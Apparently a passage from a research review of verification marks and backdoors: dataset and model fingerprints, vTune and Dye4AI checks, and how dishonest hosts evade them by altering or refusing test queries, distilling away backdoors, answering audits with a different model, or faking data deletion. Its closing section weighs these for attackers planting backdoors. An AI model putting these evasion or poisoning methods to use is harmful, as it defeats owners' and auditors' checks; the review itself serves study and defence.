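For image models trained on the marked data, the p-values ranged from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-181}$. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if the trigger had no real effect beyond the margin. Clean models gave a p-value of 1, and so did marked models tested with the wrong trigger.

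Li and colleagues also worked out how well the mark has to work. Let $n$ be the number of images, $p$ the planted rate, $b$ an upper limit on the probability that the model gives the target label without the trigger, and $\tau$ the margin of 0.2. The test succeeds if

$$\sqrt{n-1}\,(p - b - \tau) > t\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and is about 1.66 for 100 images and a 5% false-positive limit. If $b$ is 0.05, $p$ only has to be above about 33%. A company that used the data and weakened the mark from 100% to 40% would still fail the test.

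The evidence was weaker when the suspect model returned only labels, with p-values as high as 0.018. This may be because Li and colleagues used a rank test, which treats label numbers as quantities even though the numbering is arbitrary. They advise owners to choose a target near the middle of the list so that the test works better. In the experiment that gave 0.018, the trigger worked on 89% of images in a model with 200 labels, which would essentially never happen with a clean model. Counting hits, as in the trigger test, would have given overwhelming evidence from the same answers.

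*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) considers the risk that someone else might forge a mark for the same dataset. Dated commitments would help with this too, since the real owner could make theirs before releasing the data.

### Checking a fine-tuning service

A customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model usually can't watch the training, and a dishonest provider could save money by returning the original model. *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, lets the customer check by adding marked examples to the dataset, typically 0.5% of it. Each is a copy of a real example with a trigger phrase at the end of the question and a signature phrase at the start of the answer. A language model writes both phrases to suit the subject of the dataset, so they don't stand out. After fine-tuning, the customer sends about ten marked questions and looks for the signature in the answers.

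The team tried this on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Every marked question produced the signature. The team estimated that even a provider that knew how the customer had generated the signature would have about a $10^{-40}$ chance of passing by guessing it. The true chance could be higher, because the estimate uses the most likely of 1,600 sampled signatures, and others may be more likely.

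Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenAI performed the service as stated, but the test can't show that a provider used all the data. In one experiment, five marked examples were enough to make the signature appear every time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 examples, 50 of them marked, and the provider trains on a random fifth of the data. That subset would contain at least five marked examples about 98% of the time, so the model would probably pass. The paper's analysis of this kind of cheating is more reassuring because it treats each marked example as something the model must learn separately, although they all share one trigger and one signature.

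According to the paper, a failed test also can't prove that the provider skipped the training. When the team did fine-tune Llama 2, an open model, to summarise Japanese news, only 36% of marked questions produced the signature. At that rate, ten marked questions would produce at least one signature 99% of the time, but a customer who required nine out of ten would wrongly accuse the provider.

### Checking whether a service trains on chats

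Many companies want to use chatbots without their conversations being used to train the next model. *Dye4AI* (Wang, Sun and Zhai, 2024) adapts a method that engineers use to trace leaks by adding dye to a system and seeing where it comes out. The dye is a sequence of eight numbers between 0 and 65,535, derived from a secret the user holds. The user tells the chatbot that the numbers follow a pattern, asks for the next one, and corrects it until it gives the right answer. Weeks or months later, the user starts a new conversation, gives the beginning of the sequence, and asks what comes next.

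Because the numbers are random, a model that has not been trained on them has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing any one of them. When the team fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-13B on a dataset that included ten such conversations per number, the model gave five of the eight numbers correctly on the first try. The chance of doing that by luck is about 5 in $10^{23}$. The 80 planted conversations made up 0.15% of the training data. A smaller model, StableLM-3B, gave none of the numbers after the same training and only three after 50 conversations per number.

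Wang and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves rather than testing a commercial service. They also assumed that the company would train the model to reproduce the last answer in each conversation, which is ideal for the test. A company that filtered out odd conversations, or used only people's ratings of answers, could train on user data without leaving any dye in the model.

A positive result is less conclusive than it was in 2024. The method relies on a new conversation starting from scratch, but some chatbots now remember details from a user's earlier conversations. Such a chatbot could produce the numbers even if the company had never trained on them. Asking from a different account would help rule this out.

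### When the host tampers with the test

These tests work best if the suspect passes the queries to the model and returns its answers unchanged. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten published methods of marking language models when the host doesn't cooperate. The host has a copy of the marked model and knows how the marking scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret phrases. It also has no other model of the same quality, so it can't have a second model rewrite every answer.

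Many of the schemes train the model to give a secret answer word for word, which makes it unusually confident when it gives that answer. The host can detect this and push the model towards different words. Other schemes use queries that look like random characters, which the host can recognise and refuse. One scheme leaves a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and the host can learn enough of the pattern to weaken it.

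The host defeated eight of the ten schemes on 100% of queries. It succeeded 94% of the time against EditMF, which teaches the model facts about novels that don't exist, and 65% of the time against the statistical scheme. Refusing strange queries had almost no effect on the model's scores in four standard tests of ability, while altering answers usually reduced them by 5% to 10%. The attack on the statistical scheme reduced them by 8%. The study tested fairly small models, with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and did not cover agents or models that reason at length before answering.

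These success rates count individual queries, so they can make the host look safer than it is. One of the eight schemes, Chain&Hash, uses randomly chosen words as its secret answers. The host evades 100% of the queries if the owner requires the secret word to come first in the answer, but 95% if the owner accepts it anywhere. With 128 secret queries, about six would still work at the lower rate. An unrelated model would almost never produce six randomly chosen words in the right answers, so the owner would still have good evidence of copying.

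The same is true of the statistical scheme. The marks still showed up in 35% of answers, while a clean model would set off the test about 1% of the time. If the answers are independent, an owner who sent ten queries and required at least two hits would detect the copy 91% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Nasery and colleagues note that repeated queries would strengthen the owner's evidence but might also let the host work out which topic the owner was asking about and block it.

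They make four recommendations for future schemes:

- The owner's queries should look like those of ordinary users.
- The secret answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities.
- The check should not depend on the model repeating an exact text.
- The marks should be independent of one another, and the host should not be able to discover them by prompting the model.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) takes up the third of these. Its queries are questions to which the marked model gives one of two recognisable answers, and each answer stands for a 0 or a 1. Together they spell out a coded message with some redundancy, as on a scratched CD that still plays. If the code has $n$ symbols, of which $m$ carry the message, the owner can recover it as long as

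$$2e + r \le n - m,$$

where $e$ is the number of wrong symbols and $r$ the number of missing ones. With 15 symbols and a message of five, the owner could tolerate five wrong symbols or ten missing ones. A host that refused to answer would therefore do less damage per symbol than one that changed the answers. The paper tests the marks against fine-tuning, merging with other models and rewording of the questions. A host that was deliberately looking for the marks would be a harder test.

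A host can also cheat in the opposite direction, by making a test pass. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) considers an owner who pays a host to run a model and wants to check that the host hasn't modified it. The owner sends queries whose answers are likely to change if the model does. A host that recognises these queries can answer them with the original model and use the modified one for all other queries. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) accepts that simple tests of this kind can't prove which model is answering if the provider is hiding an update. It suggests publishing some of the test queries so anyone can check them, and keeping others secret and replacing them over time.

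### Evading the dataset and deletion checks

Someone who has trained a model on a marked dataset can also try to remove the mark before offering the model to the public. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* by training a second model to imitate the first one's answers to unrelated pictures. Those pictures almost never contain the trigger, so the second model has little chance to learn the backdoor while it learns the task.

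The team tried this against eleven ways of testing for dataset use, some of which don't involve a backdoor, and none detected the second model. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets trigger went from working every time to working on 1.4% of images. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for ten of the eleven methods and by 1.6 points for the other. It fell by one to three points on a harder collection of photographs with 200 classes, and by around five points in some tests on faces and medical images. In the same study, the BadNets trigger still worked 80% of the time after purification with ZIP, which is further evidence that ZIP's results vary widely between research teams.

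However, some marks that Zhu and colleagues count as evaded may still be detectable. They count a backdoor as evaded if it works less than 30% of the time, regardless of how often a clean model gives the target label. In the 200-class test, a trigger called Narcissus still worked 12.3% of the time. If a clean model gave the target label for 0.5% of triggered images, as random guessing would, an owner could send 100 triggered images, require at least four target labels, and detect the mark more than 99% of the time. The clean model's rate could be higher, since the trigger may resemble features of the target class, so an owner would have to measure it on clean models before relying on so few target labels.

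The team also considered owners who try to make their marks survive. In one test, the owner knew which pictures the evader would use and planted a backdoor that those pictures could activate, by labelling 500 photographs of tench, a kind of fish, as planes. The second model still classified 17.4% of tench photographs as planes. In another test, the owner designed a trigger to survive imitation. The strongest version worked on 94% of images in the second model, but it also worked on 93% in a model that had never seen the marked data. The trigger was useless as evidence because it fooled almost any model.

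*From Compression to Accountability* (2026) marks each authorised user's copy of a condensed dataset slightly differently, so that the owner can tell which user leaked it. These marks would also have to survive imitation to be useful against a determined thief.

#### Pretending to delete data

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies providers that only pretend to delete a user's data. It describes two ways to cheat. In the careful method, the provider retrains the model without the user's images, but replaces them with other images chosen to have a similar effect on the weights. In the fast method, the provider makes small changes to records of the original training and ends up with nearly the same model as before.

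The table shows F1 scores, which are similar to accuracy, on CIFAR-10. They come from a separate experiment in which the provider was supposed to delete 10% of the training data. The ranges cover two versions of the careful method.

| What the provider did | Chance that the trigger test reports the data as deleted | Score on the deleted images | Score on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original model | $5 \times 10^{-20}$ | 100% | 85.3% |
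| Retrained honestly | 99.8% | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| Cheated carefully | 99.7% | 82.4%–83.8% | 81.9%–83.1% |
| Cheated fast | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 100% | 85.2% |

The careful method passes the trigger test as often as honest retraining does. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the test is fragile, but their other results suggest that little remains for the test to detect. The model produced by the careful method does about as well on the deleted images as an honestly retrained one, so it seems to have kept almost nothing specific to them. The method also takes at least as long as honest retraining. It may help more when the deleted data comes unevenly from different classes, where one version raised the score on new images from 65.2% to 67.3%, although scores varied by four to six points between runs.

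The fast method would be much more tempting to a dishonest provider because it saves time and keeps the model's full performance, but the trigger test catches it almost every time. The careful method could still cause the problem that *TAPE* raised, where the mark disappears but some of the benefit of the user's genuine data remains. It removes the backdoor completely by replacing a marked 3 labelled 7 with a real 7, but it replaces the genuine images with close lookalikes.

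### What carries over to attackers

The hosts in these studies know there is a mark and roughly how it works, and they are willing to make their service slightly worse to hide it. An ordinary provider may not know that anyone has planted a backdoor. It would have little reason to change its model's most confident answers or accept a 5% loss of ability, so testing should usually be easier for an attacker checking an ordinary service than for an owner checking a thief's.

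Some of the countermeasures, however, don't require the provider to suspect anything. Nasery and colleagues took the idea of refusing strange queries from defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A provider that uses such a filter to stop jailbreaks could also block a trigger made of random symbols without knowing it was a trigger.

Imitation could also remove a backdoor by accident. Companies often train a small, cheap model on the answers of a larger one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the pictures used for this did not have to be carefully chosen. Random photographs cut the success rate of the Narcissus trigger on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 8%. A provider that replaced its digit reader with a smaller version trained this way to save money might therefore remove the contributor's backdoor. But if it trained the smaller model on the original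 contributed images, the backdoor could pass to the new model.

Selective answering is less of a problem for an attacker than for an honest owner. A host can evade the owner's test by recognising it and treating other users differently. A provider that doesn't know about the backdoor can't single out the attacker's test queries in this way.

An honest contributor who gets only three 7s from 30 marked images can ask the provider to rerun the images with its filters off, ask for a contract that guarantees the right to such a rerun, or ask a court to have an expert examine the weights. An attacker can't make any of these requests without revealing the trigger.
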